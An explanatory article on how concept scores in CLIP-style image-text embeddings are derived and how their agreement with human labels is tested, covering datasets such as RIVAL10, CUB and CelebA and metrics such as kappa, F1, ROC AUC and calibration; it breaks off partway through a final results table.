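# Testing concept directions in CLIP-style embeddings against human judgement

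## CLIP embeddings and concept directions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers. The other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. Each list is called an embedding. It is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. To find photographs of metallic objects, a user can compute the embedding of the caption "a photo of a metallic object" and measure how closely each photograph's embedding points in the same direction.

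Researchers use this method to detect concepts, meaning properties or parts that people can name and judge present or absent in an image, such as wheels or a striped belly. The vector that represents a concept is called a concept direction. The method works the same way in CLIP's many related models, including OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and ALIGN. It takes almost no compute and always returns a number, but that number may not match what people see in the image, so it has to be tested against their judgement.

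### Training on captions

The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The image encoder computes an embedding for each image, and the text encoder computes one for each caption. Each encoder ends with a learned linear projection that gives image and text embeddings the same number of dimensions. The training program then rescales every embedding to length one and computes the similarity between every image and every caption in the batch. There are about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs.

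The loss measures how well the encoders match each image to its caption among the 32,768 captions, and each caption to its image. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of correct pairs and lower that of incorrect ones. Images and texts share a space because the loss compares them directly, so lowering it requires giving an image and its caption similar directions.

This procedure doesn't target specific properties such as metal or wheels, so an embedding will carry information about metal to the extent that captions mention it or that it helps distinguish one captioned picture from another. The procedure puts less pressure on the embedding to encode properties that people see at once but seldom write down, so captions may well retrieve those properties poorly.

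Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that image and text embeddings sit in two separate regions of the shared space, and named this the modality gap. They argued that an untrained deep network already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders start with two cones, which contrastive training then keeps apart. However, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts experiments that rule out initialisation as the cause. For concept detection, the cause matters less than the geometry. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding accounts for most but not all of the gap, and that image-only information occupies linear subspaces separate from the information both encoders share.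 If that is right, an image embedding can contain something visible that no caption's embedding will pick out.

### From cosine to concept score

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The concept score of an image is the cosine between its embedding and the concept direction. The cosine is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

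In an invented three-dimensional example, a photo of a truck has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the direction for "metallic" is (2, 2, 1). Their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the score, which is their cosine similarity, is 8/9, or 0.89. A photo of a dog at (1, 2, −2) also has length 3, but its dot product with the direction is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, so its score is 0.44. Turning these scores into a concept detector requires a rule, usually a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 classifies only the truck as metallic, while a threshold of 0.4 classifies both the truck and the dog as metallic.

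Real scores include an offset that this toy example leaves out. Image embeddings cluster in their own region, so every photo has some similarity to a given caption regardless of what it shows, and the amount differs between captions. Suppose a photo scores 0.24 on "metallic" and 0.26 on "wheels", while the average photo scores 0.20 and 0.25. Subtracting the average image embedding before taking plain inner products leaves 0.04 for "metallic" and 0.01 for "wheels", so "metallic" now scores higher. The ranking of different photos on "metallic" alone doesn't change, because each photo loses the same 0.20.

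Centring the embeddings therefore hardly matters for sorting images by one concept, but it can determine which of two concepts scores higher on the same image. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) defines the concept score with raw cosines. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, centres both the image and the concept embeddings before comparing them.

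### Four ways to get a concept direction

The easiest way to get a concept direction is to average the embeddings of several captions. For "metallic", Mangal and colleagues wrote captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object", ran each through CLIP's text encoder and took the mean. This text-derived direction requires no labelled images. Averaging helps because each wording gives a slightly different embedding. In the CLIP paper, combining 80 caption templates improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Averaging can't resolve an ambiguous word, such as the CLIP paper's example of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, because all 80 templates would contain the same word.

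A concept direction can also come from a linear probe, which is trained on labelled images. The researcher computes embeddings x for images with and without the concept, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. The weight vector w is the concept direction. A text-derived direction has the same form, but its weights come from the text encoder rather than from labels, so the two are easy to compare. On most of the datasets in the CLIP paper, classifiers made from text scored 10 to 25 points below probes trained on the same embeddings. When a text-derived direction fails, the embedding may therefore still contain the information along another direction. This probably also applies to parts and properties, although most of the CLIP paper's tests concerned whole categories. A weakness of probes is that the fitted weights will reflect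 anything that separates the two groups of images, including the background.

Subtracting the embeddings of opposite words gives a third kind of direction. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (Bux, Rios and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the embedding of "traditional" from that of "modern" and rescales the result to length one. The subtraction is meant to remove a large common component that dominates the embeddings of single words. For a two-dimensional example, let "tall" be (5, 1) and "short" be (5, −1). Their cosine is 24/26, or 0.92, so they look like near-synonyms. Subtracting "short" from "tall" removes the shared first coordinate and leaves (0, 2), which points along the one coordinate where they differ.

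*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.72 for 71 pairs of opposites in CLIP. Concepts paired with their own negations ("X" and "not X") reached 0.87, which is higher than the average similarity between a photograph and its true caption. Centring lowered the two figures to 0.14 and 0.61, still far from the −1 of opposite directions. A low score for "metallic" is therefore not geometric evidence for "not metallic". Subtracting an opposite works only for concepts with a real antonym, so it can't be used for "wheels", for example. Bux and colleagues left out pairs like "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" because their embeddings were almost identical.

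All of these methods start from a concept that somebody chose, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the embeddings. It is a network that learns a large set of directions and represents each embedding as a sum of a few of them. Each unit of the network, or latent, has one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is one of several works that train such networks on CLIP's activations. The latents are unlabelled, so a person or a second procedure has to label each one by looking at what activates it, and the match between label and latent also has to be checked.

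### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the evidence about concept scores comes from concept bottleneck models, a type of classifier that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived and named in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). These models compute f(g(x)), where g scores an image x on a fixed list of concepts and f predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues built one that graded knee arthritis from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bird models misclassified between 20% and 24% of test photos, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. But a user can see which concepts led to a prediction, and can overwrite a wrong concept score and watch the prediction change. Koh and colleagues made clear that this is useful only if the predicted concepts agree with the true ones.

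Their models learned the concepts from human annotations, which few datasets have. Many later designs use CLIP for supervision instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants. Some feed CLIP's cosine scores straight into the final classifier, and others train a separate network to reproduce those scores. In the "label-free" version, a language model also writes the list of concepts (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026), and no human judges which concepts apply to which images.

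Papers on post-hoc concept bottleneck models have mostly reported classification accuracy, which is poor evidence about the concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) reports that accuracy stayed competitive when the concept directions were replaced with random ones. To see why, suppose the useful part of an embedding is two numbers, p and q, and two meaningless "concepts" measure 3p + q and p − 2q. A classifier that receives both scores can solve for p and q and use them directly. The paper proves a general version of this result: if the embeddings fill only an m-dimensional subspace and the original classifier is linear, m random scores are enough to recover its predictions exactly.

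Trained concept scores can carry unintended information in the same way, which is called leakage. For example, a score labelled "young" may contain information about the final class that youth does not account for.

### Carrying another model's embeddings into CLIP's space

Most vision models have no text encoder, so nobody can query them with captions. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, found a way around this. Before then, the standard method for such models was the concept activation vector, a direction that researchers derived from example images with and without the concept, at the cost of collecting a new set of examples for every concept. Moayeri and colleagues passed the same ImageNet pictures through the other model and through CLIP's image encoder, and fitted an affine map (a matrix M and an offset d) that predicts the second embedding from the first:

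minimise the average of ‖M f(x) + d − g(x)‖² over the training images x

Here f(x) is the other model's embedding and g(x) is CLIP's. After one round of fitting, the mapped embeddings are in CLIP's space, so any caption can serve as a concept direction for them. Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping the caption into the other model's space, but found that this worked less well.

They tested the idea on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photos in ten classes with human labels for attributes. Attribute scores from a mapped ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, reached a ROC AUC of about 0.8. ROC AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.8 is decent but far from reliable. A bottleneck model built on those scores classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the human attribute labels.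 It is a little suspicious that such imperfect scores do nearly as well as the human labels, and leakage is the obvious possible explanation.

The map is also an approximation. Mangal and colleagues fitted one from a ResNet18 classifier, whose reasoning they wanted to check, and it explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings on test images. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly classifies a photo of a plane, but the ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. CLIP's classification rule also gives "ship" when it is applied to the ResNet18's mapped embedding. This is arguably the right result for someone studying the ResNet18, since the map has preserved that model's mistake. But a concept score computed through the map is therefore a different detector from one computed with CLIP alone, and validating one does not validate the other.

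### What the name of a direction leaves open

A text-derived direction is called "metallic" because the caption used to derive it contains that word. The same formula would also produce scores for a misspelling or a word with no visual meaning. Bux and colleagues therefore included inapplicable pairs, such as loud and quiet, when they had six models rank 4,950 plain grey 3D objects along pairs of adjectives. The models' rankings still agreed slightly on those pairs, with an average rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.36 for pairs like elegant and messy and 0.44 for geometric pairs like tall and short. So some of the agreement among models does not reflect the property named by the adjectives, and even the higher figures, as Bux and colleagues point out, do not imply agreement with people.

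Further training can also change a direction so that it no longer matches its label. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) started from caption embeddings and then adjusted the directions, keeping their labels, so that the concept scores would reproduce CLIP's class predictions. When they gave that goal much more weight, accuracy rose slightly, and concepts unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations.

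When somebody writes that a model "represents" metallic, they may be making any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The embedding space has structure that random noise would not produce.
2. The concept score agrees with human labels.
3. The score responds to this concept, and not to things that usually accompany it.
4. A model uses the concept when it makes its decisions.

The first claim can be tested without human labels and is not about any particular concept. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found clear evidence of such structure for ImageNet photos and none for white noise. They also warn that noise can yield components that look interpretable, so convincing example images do not establish even the first claim.

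Moayeri and colleagues' figure of 0.8 measures agreement with human labels. A score can agree with those labels and still have little to do with the concept. In a collection of trucks and dogs, for example, a pure truck detector will agree very well with human labels for "wheels". Comparing images within one class removes that shortcut, and CLIP can then do poorly. According to *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), CLIP gave bird photos of the same class almost identical average scores whether or not the concept was present.

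The claim about use calls for an experiment on the model, not just on the score. Canizales and colleagues, for instance, erase a concept from an image's embedding by changing the embedding until its score for that concept is zero, then check whether the classifier's answer changes. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. Any error in a direction's label also carries over into the interpretation of the experiment. If the direction called "harbour" responds to open water, and erasing it makes the classifier stop answering "ship", the result shows that the classifier depends on open water.

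## Fixing the detector and the human labels before the test

A researcher testing whether a "metallic" score agrees with people has to choose captions, a threshold, a set of photos and a source of human labels. These choices all affect the result, so a researcher who makes them after seeing it can report respectable agreement even for a score that contains no information.

If a score is pure noise, a threshold fixed in advance will correctly classify half of 20 test photos on average, when ten of them show something metallic. If the researcher tries every threshold on those photos and keeps the best one, average accuracy rises to about 62%. With 200 photos split the same way, it is still about 54%. Trying several sets of captions and keeping the best would raise it further.

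### Wording the captions

Some properties of a caption affect CLIP's score whether or not the caption fits the photo. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) studied this on a benchmark that pairs each caption with a matching photo and with one that differs in its subject, verb or object. Six-word captions paired with the wrong photo often scored as high as three-word captions paired with the right one. Concrete words raised the scores of both photos, but raised the wrong photo's score more. Common words also raised both scores, with little effect on the gap between them. These are correlations across different captions, so part of the length effect may come from what longer captions describe.

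Using the same caption templates for every concept matters most when the test compares two concepts on one image. If "wheels" gets a one-word caption and "metallic" gets "a photo of a metallic object", "metallic" may score higher just because its caption is longer. Shared templates remove most of that difference, but not the effect of the concept words themselves.

Wording also changes where a direction points. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, measured this in word embeddings, which are vectors computed from text alone. They built a "size" direction by subtracting each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge", giving nine difference vectors, and used the average of all nine. Across their features, the cosine between one such vector and the mean of the other eight averaged only 0.53. This is well above the 0.10 they found between directions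 for different features, but the vectors are far from interchangeable. The size of the effect may differ in CLIP, whose text encoder reads whole captions, but the remedy is still to average the embeddings of several captions and publish the list, as Mangal and colleagues did. It also helps to report how much the result varies when each caption is used alone.

### The threshold and the test photos

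*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) learns the detector's threshold from data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) counts a sparse autoencoder latent as active whenever its value is above zero. Zero is a natural cut-off for these latents because the network sets most of them to exactly zero on any given image. It is a much less meaningful cut-off for a caption's cosine, given the offset in raw scores.

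The safest approach is to choose captions and thresholds on one set of labelled photos and test them on another, which nobody scores until the choices are final. Mangal and colleagues separated their data this way. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's photos in RIVAL10's 21,000-photo training set had it, then checked the resulting expectations on the 5,000 test photos.

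Keeping those sets apart doesn't guarantee that the test photos are new to the model. Caltech warns users of CUB, its dataset of bird photographs, that some images also appear in ImageNet and that Flickr photos used to train a network may include test images. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* that the test set of their RIVAL10 dataset also overlaps with ImageNet. CLIP's training images may well include photos from both CUB and RIVAL10. That wouldn't have given CLIP the attribute labels, but it could make its embeddings of these photos unusually good. Testing on a few hundred new photographs would be a useful check.

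### What to ask people

The most direct human evidence is a per-image label, where someone looks at a photo and says whether the concept is present. These labels still need a written definition of the concept, because raters might disagree only about what the word means, such as whether "metallic" covers a chrome bumper on a plastic toy car. Graded ratings, such as a slider from 0 to 100, don't force a yes or no on such cases, and they let researchers test whether the detector's score rises with the amount of metal.

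Some concepts, like bone spurs on an X-ray, need expert labelers. For others, experts may answer a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. Koh and colleagues describe CUB workers who disagreed about whether a bird's belly was red or rufous, a reddish brown. An ornithologist would probably be more consistent, but a researcher who claims a detector matches the ordinary use of "red" needs labels from ordinary people.

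Class-level labels take the least work, since one decision covers every photo of a species. They record what is typical of the class, which may not be visible in a given photo.

In a forced-choice task, raters compare images, such as by choosing which of two photos looks more metallic. They don't have to decide how much metal is enough, but they have to choose even when neither photo shows any. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes a task in which raters could answer "can't tell" when picking the odd one out of three images with respect to an aspect such as lighting. The study discarded any aspect that three or more raters marked "can't tell" in the test set. It also excluded people who failed a check, included in every session, in which two of the three images were identical. The plan should also include rules like these, because dropping the hard cases makes any detector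 look better.

"Uncertain" answers also need a rule. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) used chest X-rays labelled positive, negative or uncertain, and recoded every "uncertain" as negative. Under that rule, a detector that finds a real abnormality in an "uncertain" image is marked wrong. Excluding those images or counting them as positive would give different results.

### How three common datasets got their labels

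RIVAL10's 26,484 photos have yes-or-no labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels, horns and metallic. Moayeri and colleagues gave a 20-image exam to 218 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Ninety passed, and 39 of them did the labelling. About one image in 25 was a hidden check with reference answers from trusted graduate students. On average, 81% of the attributes workers marked on these images were in the reference answers (precision), and workers marked 84% of the attributes in the reference answers (recall).

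In a second round, workers outlined each attribute that the first round had marked, and could remove false positives. They did not outline attributes that the first round had missed, so those stayed labelled "absent", and a detector that correctly finds one, such as an overlooked wheel, will be scored as wrong. The final labels average 4.26 attributes per photo. If the second round removed every false positive and recall was 0.84 throughout, the true average is about 5.1, and roughly 6% of the "absent" labels are wrong.

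CUB has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) took its 312 attributes from an online bird identification tool and had Mechanical Turk workers answer 28 questions about each photo, such as what colour the belly was. For each photo, five workers marked the position of each body part, but only one, who was not a bird expert, judged the attributes and gave a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

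Most work on concept bottleneck models uses a different version of these labels. Koh and colleagues thought the original labels were too noisy, so they gave every photo of a species that species' majority label. If workers marked black wings in 35 of a species' 60 photos, all 60 now count as having black wings, even any that don't show the wings. Koh and colleagues then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left the 112 used in their bird models. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same practice and lists several later papers that do too, but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases. A photo labeled with the wrong species also gets that species' attributes, and bird experts have found that at least 4% of the species labels in such datasets are wrong.

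*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' labels for each image agree with the majority labels for each species on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers marked "definitely" discarded 45% of the pairs and raised agreement to only 84%. Agreement should have risen sharply if careless guesses explained the difference, so the two versions seem to measure different things. Against the majority labels, a detector that reports exactly what the worker saw would score only about 82%, while a model can score 100% by recognising the species.

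CelebA has about 200,000 photos of faces, and a commercial labelling company marked each one for 40 yes-or-no attributes. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that a manual check found 85% of the labels correct. At that rate, a perfect detector would agree with about 85% of CelebA's labels.

The average hides large differences between attributes. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 of the faces. They disagreed on 512 faces for "high cheekbones", 490 for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face", about as often as if they had tossed coins. Agreement with a single label for "pointy nose" therefore seems to establish very little. For "no beard", *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) points out that the two annotators agreed with each other on at least 95% of faces but differed widely from CelebA's own labels. People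 can therefore judge that attribute reliably, but a researcher would have to collect new labels.

### Inter-rater reliability and the noise ceiling

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people who judge the same items independently give the same answers. For yes-or-no labels, the percentage of matching answers can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose two raters each mark horns in 10% of photos and agree on 90% of photos. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

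κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For graded ratings, researchers usually correlate one rater's answers with another's or with the average of the others.

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with human labels that a detector could be expected to reach, given how much people agree with each other. Calculating it requires at least two independent judgements of some of the same images, which CUB's attribute labels don't include. A researcher using CUB would have to recruit new raters for a sample of the photos.

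### A worked case from word embeddings

Grand and colleagues give a full example of this procedure. They tested whether directions in word embeddings could recover how people rank things, such as animals by size or sports by danger. They began with 56 pairings of a category and a feature, most with about 50 items. For each pairing, 25 people placed every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labelled with the same words that defined the direction, so the human ratings and the model's scores were based on the same contrast.

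Grand and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings, because some people use more of the slider than others, and excluded anyone whose answers agreed unusually poorly with the rest. They also dropped four pairings, including clothing by size, on which the raters hardly agreed. They chose which pairings to drop from the human ratings alone, so the choice couldn't favour pairings where the embeddings did well. Setting the cut-off in advance would still have been better.

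Across the remaining 52 pairings, the median correlation between the embeddings and the average human rating was 0.47. Individual correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. The median fell to 0.18 when the direction used only one end of the scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", and to 0 when it used only the other end.

To measure reliability, Grand and colleagues correlated each rater with the average of the others, which gave a median of 0.76. They treated this as an upper bound and divided by it:

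adjusted correlation = correlation with people / inter-rater reliability

Dividing the two medians gives 0.47/0.76 = 0.62. The paper reports 0.61, presumably because it adjusted each pairing before taking the median.

However, the 0.76 measures how well one person predicts the group, so it isn't really a ceiling for the embeddings, which were predicting the much less noisy average of 25 people. Suppose that each rating is a shared value plus the rater's own independent noise. A reliability of 0.76 then implies that a detector that measured the shared value exactly would correlate at about 0.99 with the 25-person average. With that ceiling, the adjusted figure is 0.48. The 0.61 is still informative as a comparison with a typical individual rater. The two benchmarks give quite different impressions, but either is reasonable if the researcher names it beforehand.

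Grand and colleagues' second measure shows another way an adjustment can inflate a score. Embeddings put 65% of item pairs in the same order as people did, and people agreed with each other on 73%. The paper divides the first figure by the second to get an adjusted score of 90%. But random ordering would match people on 50% of pairs, and the same division would turn that into 68%. Measured from the 50% baseline, the embeddings gained 15 of the 23 available points, or about 65%.

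The choice of items also affects both the correlation with human ratings and the reliability of those ratings. For the 31 pairings with statistically significant results, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, and reliability fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Similarly, an image set of only fire engines and kittens would produce high agreement on "metallic", both among people and between people and the detector, but it would be a poor test of photos that fall between those extremes.

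The same design works directly for images. Twenty-five people rate the same photos for "metallic", and the researcher correlates each photo's average rating with its concept score. Bux and colleagues' study of 3D objects is similar, but it compares models only with one another.

### When a model stands in for the raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a second model instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* is unusual in checking such a substitute against human judgement. It proposes a monosemanticity score, which measures how far a unit of a network responds to one kind of thing. The score averages the similarity between pairs of images, as computed by a separate vision model, DINOv2, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

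To check the score against human judgement, 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of units from CLIP, from sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, and from one trained on the related model SigLIP. For each pair, they saw the 16 photos that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the paper reports that their majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% for units with almost equal scores. For those furthest apart, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. The planned benchmark files contain only the majority answers, so a noise ceiling can't be calculated from them.

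This is good evidence that the score tracks what people see as a coherent set of images. It doesn't test whether a concept label is right, because 16 photos of trucks look coherent whether the unit is labelled "truck", "wheels" or "metallic". To test the label "metallic", the same workers could have been asked which set showed more metal.

Computing the monosemanticity score with CLIP instead of DINOv2 changed agreement with the workers by at most six percentage points at any gap in DINOv2 score. But the average score of CLIP's original units rose from about 0.01 to 0.48, so a score of 0.5 means little unless the reader knows which model produced it.

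A measure that passes one test can still fail at a related task. When Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over whole autoencoders, the average hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one or from random activations. They note that the score wasn't designed for that use.

The risk is greatest when CLIP, or a model trained on similar data, is used to judge CLIP's own concept scores, because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose a detector and a judge are each right about 80% of photos. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of photos. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every photo, even though the detector is still wrong about one in five. For example, if both label every truck as having visible wheels, comparing their labels won't reveal the errors on trucks whose wheels are hidden. The same problem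 arises when a label-free concept bottleneck model learns to reproduce CLIP's scores and is then tested against them.

A model judge provides no human noise ceiling either. CLIP always gives the same photo and caption the same score, but that consistency is not evidence that people agree on what a pointy nose is.

Models can still reduce human work. To make pairs of images that differ by one object, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator remove the object and a classifier check that it was gone. People then inspected every pair that was kept.

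## Measuring agreement with human labels

With the detector and the labels fixed, a researcher can count how often the two agree. Suppose people have labelled 200 of 1,000 test photos "metallic". The detector flags 300 photos, and 120 of those are among the 200. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Detector: present | Detector: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: present | 120 | 80 | 200 |
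| People: absent | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

### Yes-or-no answers

Five common measures summarise these counts. The last two columns below show the scores of detectors that give the same answer for every photo.

| Measure | Question | This detector | Always "absent" | Always "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do the detector and the labels agree? | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
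| Precision | What share of the flagged photos have the concept? | 0.40 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Recall | What share of the photos with the concept does the detector flag? | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | How good are precision and recall together? | 0.48 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance? | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is (120 + 620) / 1,000 = 0.74, lower than the 0.80 scored by a detector that never finds any metal. Most concepts are absent from most photos, so accuracy means little without that baseline, which some papers leave out. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP to match bird photos to 312 attribute names without training on labelled birds. They report a concept accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a model trained on the human labels. In the 112-attribute version of CUB, which leaves out the rarest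 attributes, only 20% of labels are "present", according to Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) in *Concepts Worth Having*. If concept accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, always answering "absent" for all 312 attributes would probably score above 80%, higher than both models.

Precision is 120/300 and recall is 120/200. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, so either figure alone is easy to inflate. F1 combines them:

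F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.95 has an ordinary average of 0.50 but an F1 of about 0.10. People also tend to forget F1's baseline. Flagging every photo in the example gives an F1 of 0.33, so 0.48 is less impressive than it looks.

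Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier for pairs of human raters, can also measure agreement between a person and a detector. Chance agreement here is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32. A researcher can compare this figure with the kappa between two people who labelled the same photos.

Many papers report "macro" versions of these measures, which give every category equal weight however rare it is. For a yes-or-no concept, macro F1 is often the average of the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent". In the example, those are 0.48 and 0.83, so macro F1 is 0.65. The same detector can therefore have an F1 of 0.48 in one paper and 0.65 in another. Always answering "absent" would give a macro F1 of 0.44, so a macro F1 in the 0.40s may be no better than a constant answer.

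Errors in the human labels also affect these figures. If 6% of the "absent" labels are wrong, as the earlier estimate for RIVAL10 suggests, about 48 of the 800 "absent" photos actually show metal. A detector that flags 60% of metallic photos would flag about 29 of them, and these would be counted as false positives. Its true precision would be 149/300, or 0.50 instead of 0.40.

### Rankings and graded ratings

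All five measures depend on the threshold, but ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose five photos, sorted from the highest score to the lowest, are metallic, plain, plain, metallic and plain. There are six ways to pair a metallic photo with a plain one. The first metallic photo scores higher than all three plain ones and the second scores higher than one, so ROC AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

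ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The false-positive rate is the fraction of photos without the concept that the detector flags. In the 1,000-photo example it is 180/800, or 0.225, and that detector's threshold corresponds to one point on the curve.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on how rare a concept is, which makes it convenient for comparing concepts but can hide low precision on rare ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 photos were metallic, a detector with the same recall of 0.60 and false-positive rate of 0.225 would find 12 of them and raise about 220 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.40 to 0.05, although its position on the ROC curve would stay the same.

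Researchers usually calculate the area under the precision-recall curve as average precision. They go down the ranked list, note the precision at each photo that has the concept, and average those values. In the five-photo list, the metallic photos rank first and fourth, so the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, and average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the concept's prevalence (the share of photos that have it), so 0.30 is poor if a quarter of the photos have the concept and very good if only 1% do. *CLIPin* (2025) reports ROC AUC to measure overall discrimination and mean average precision to measure performance on rare labels.

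For graded human ratings, the usual choice is a rank correlation, which measures how far the detector and the raters put the photos in the same order. Spearman's version replaces ratings and scores by their ranks. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a photo's two ranks and n is the number of photos. If people rank five photos 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for "metallic" and the detector ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A rank correlation takes account of differences among the metallic photos, such as a chrome bumper against a whole steel wall, which a yes-or-no label ignores.

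### Calibration

A detector can rank photos well and still give misleading probabilities. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the photos it scores at 0.7 have the concept. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of photos in it. The result depends on where the bins begin and end.

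Debole and colleagues therefore use a cumulative version. They sort the n images by stated probability and keep a running total:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (R_j − S_j), summed over the first k images

S_j is the probability the detector assigns to the concept being present in image j, and R_j is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The total starts at zero, and the error is the distance between its highest and lowest points. If a detector assigns a probability of 1 to all 1,000 photos in the example, the total ends at (200 − 1,000) / 1,000 = −0.8, so the error is 0.8.

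A low calibration error doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that outputs 0.2 for every photo is almost perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the photos are metallic, but its ROC AUC is 0.5. Conversely, a detector that outputs 0.6 for the 14% of images that have a concept and 0.4 for the rest classifies every image correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but its calibration error is 0.34.

### How well do model-made labels match the originals?

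In their 2025 study of concept bottleneck models, Debole and colleagues compared annotations from three models with the existing labels of CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d. Shapes3d consists of computer-rendered objects with 42 concepts covering shape, size and the colours of the object, floor and wall. Grounding DINO finds objects matching a text description and draws boxes around them. LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. The table gives macro precision and macro recall.

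| Annotator | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
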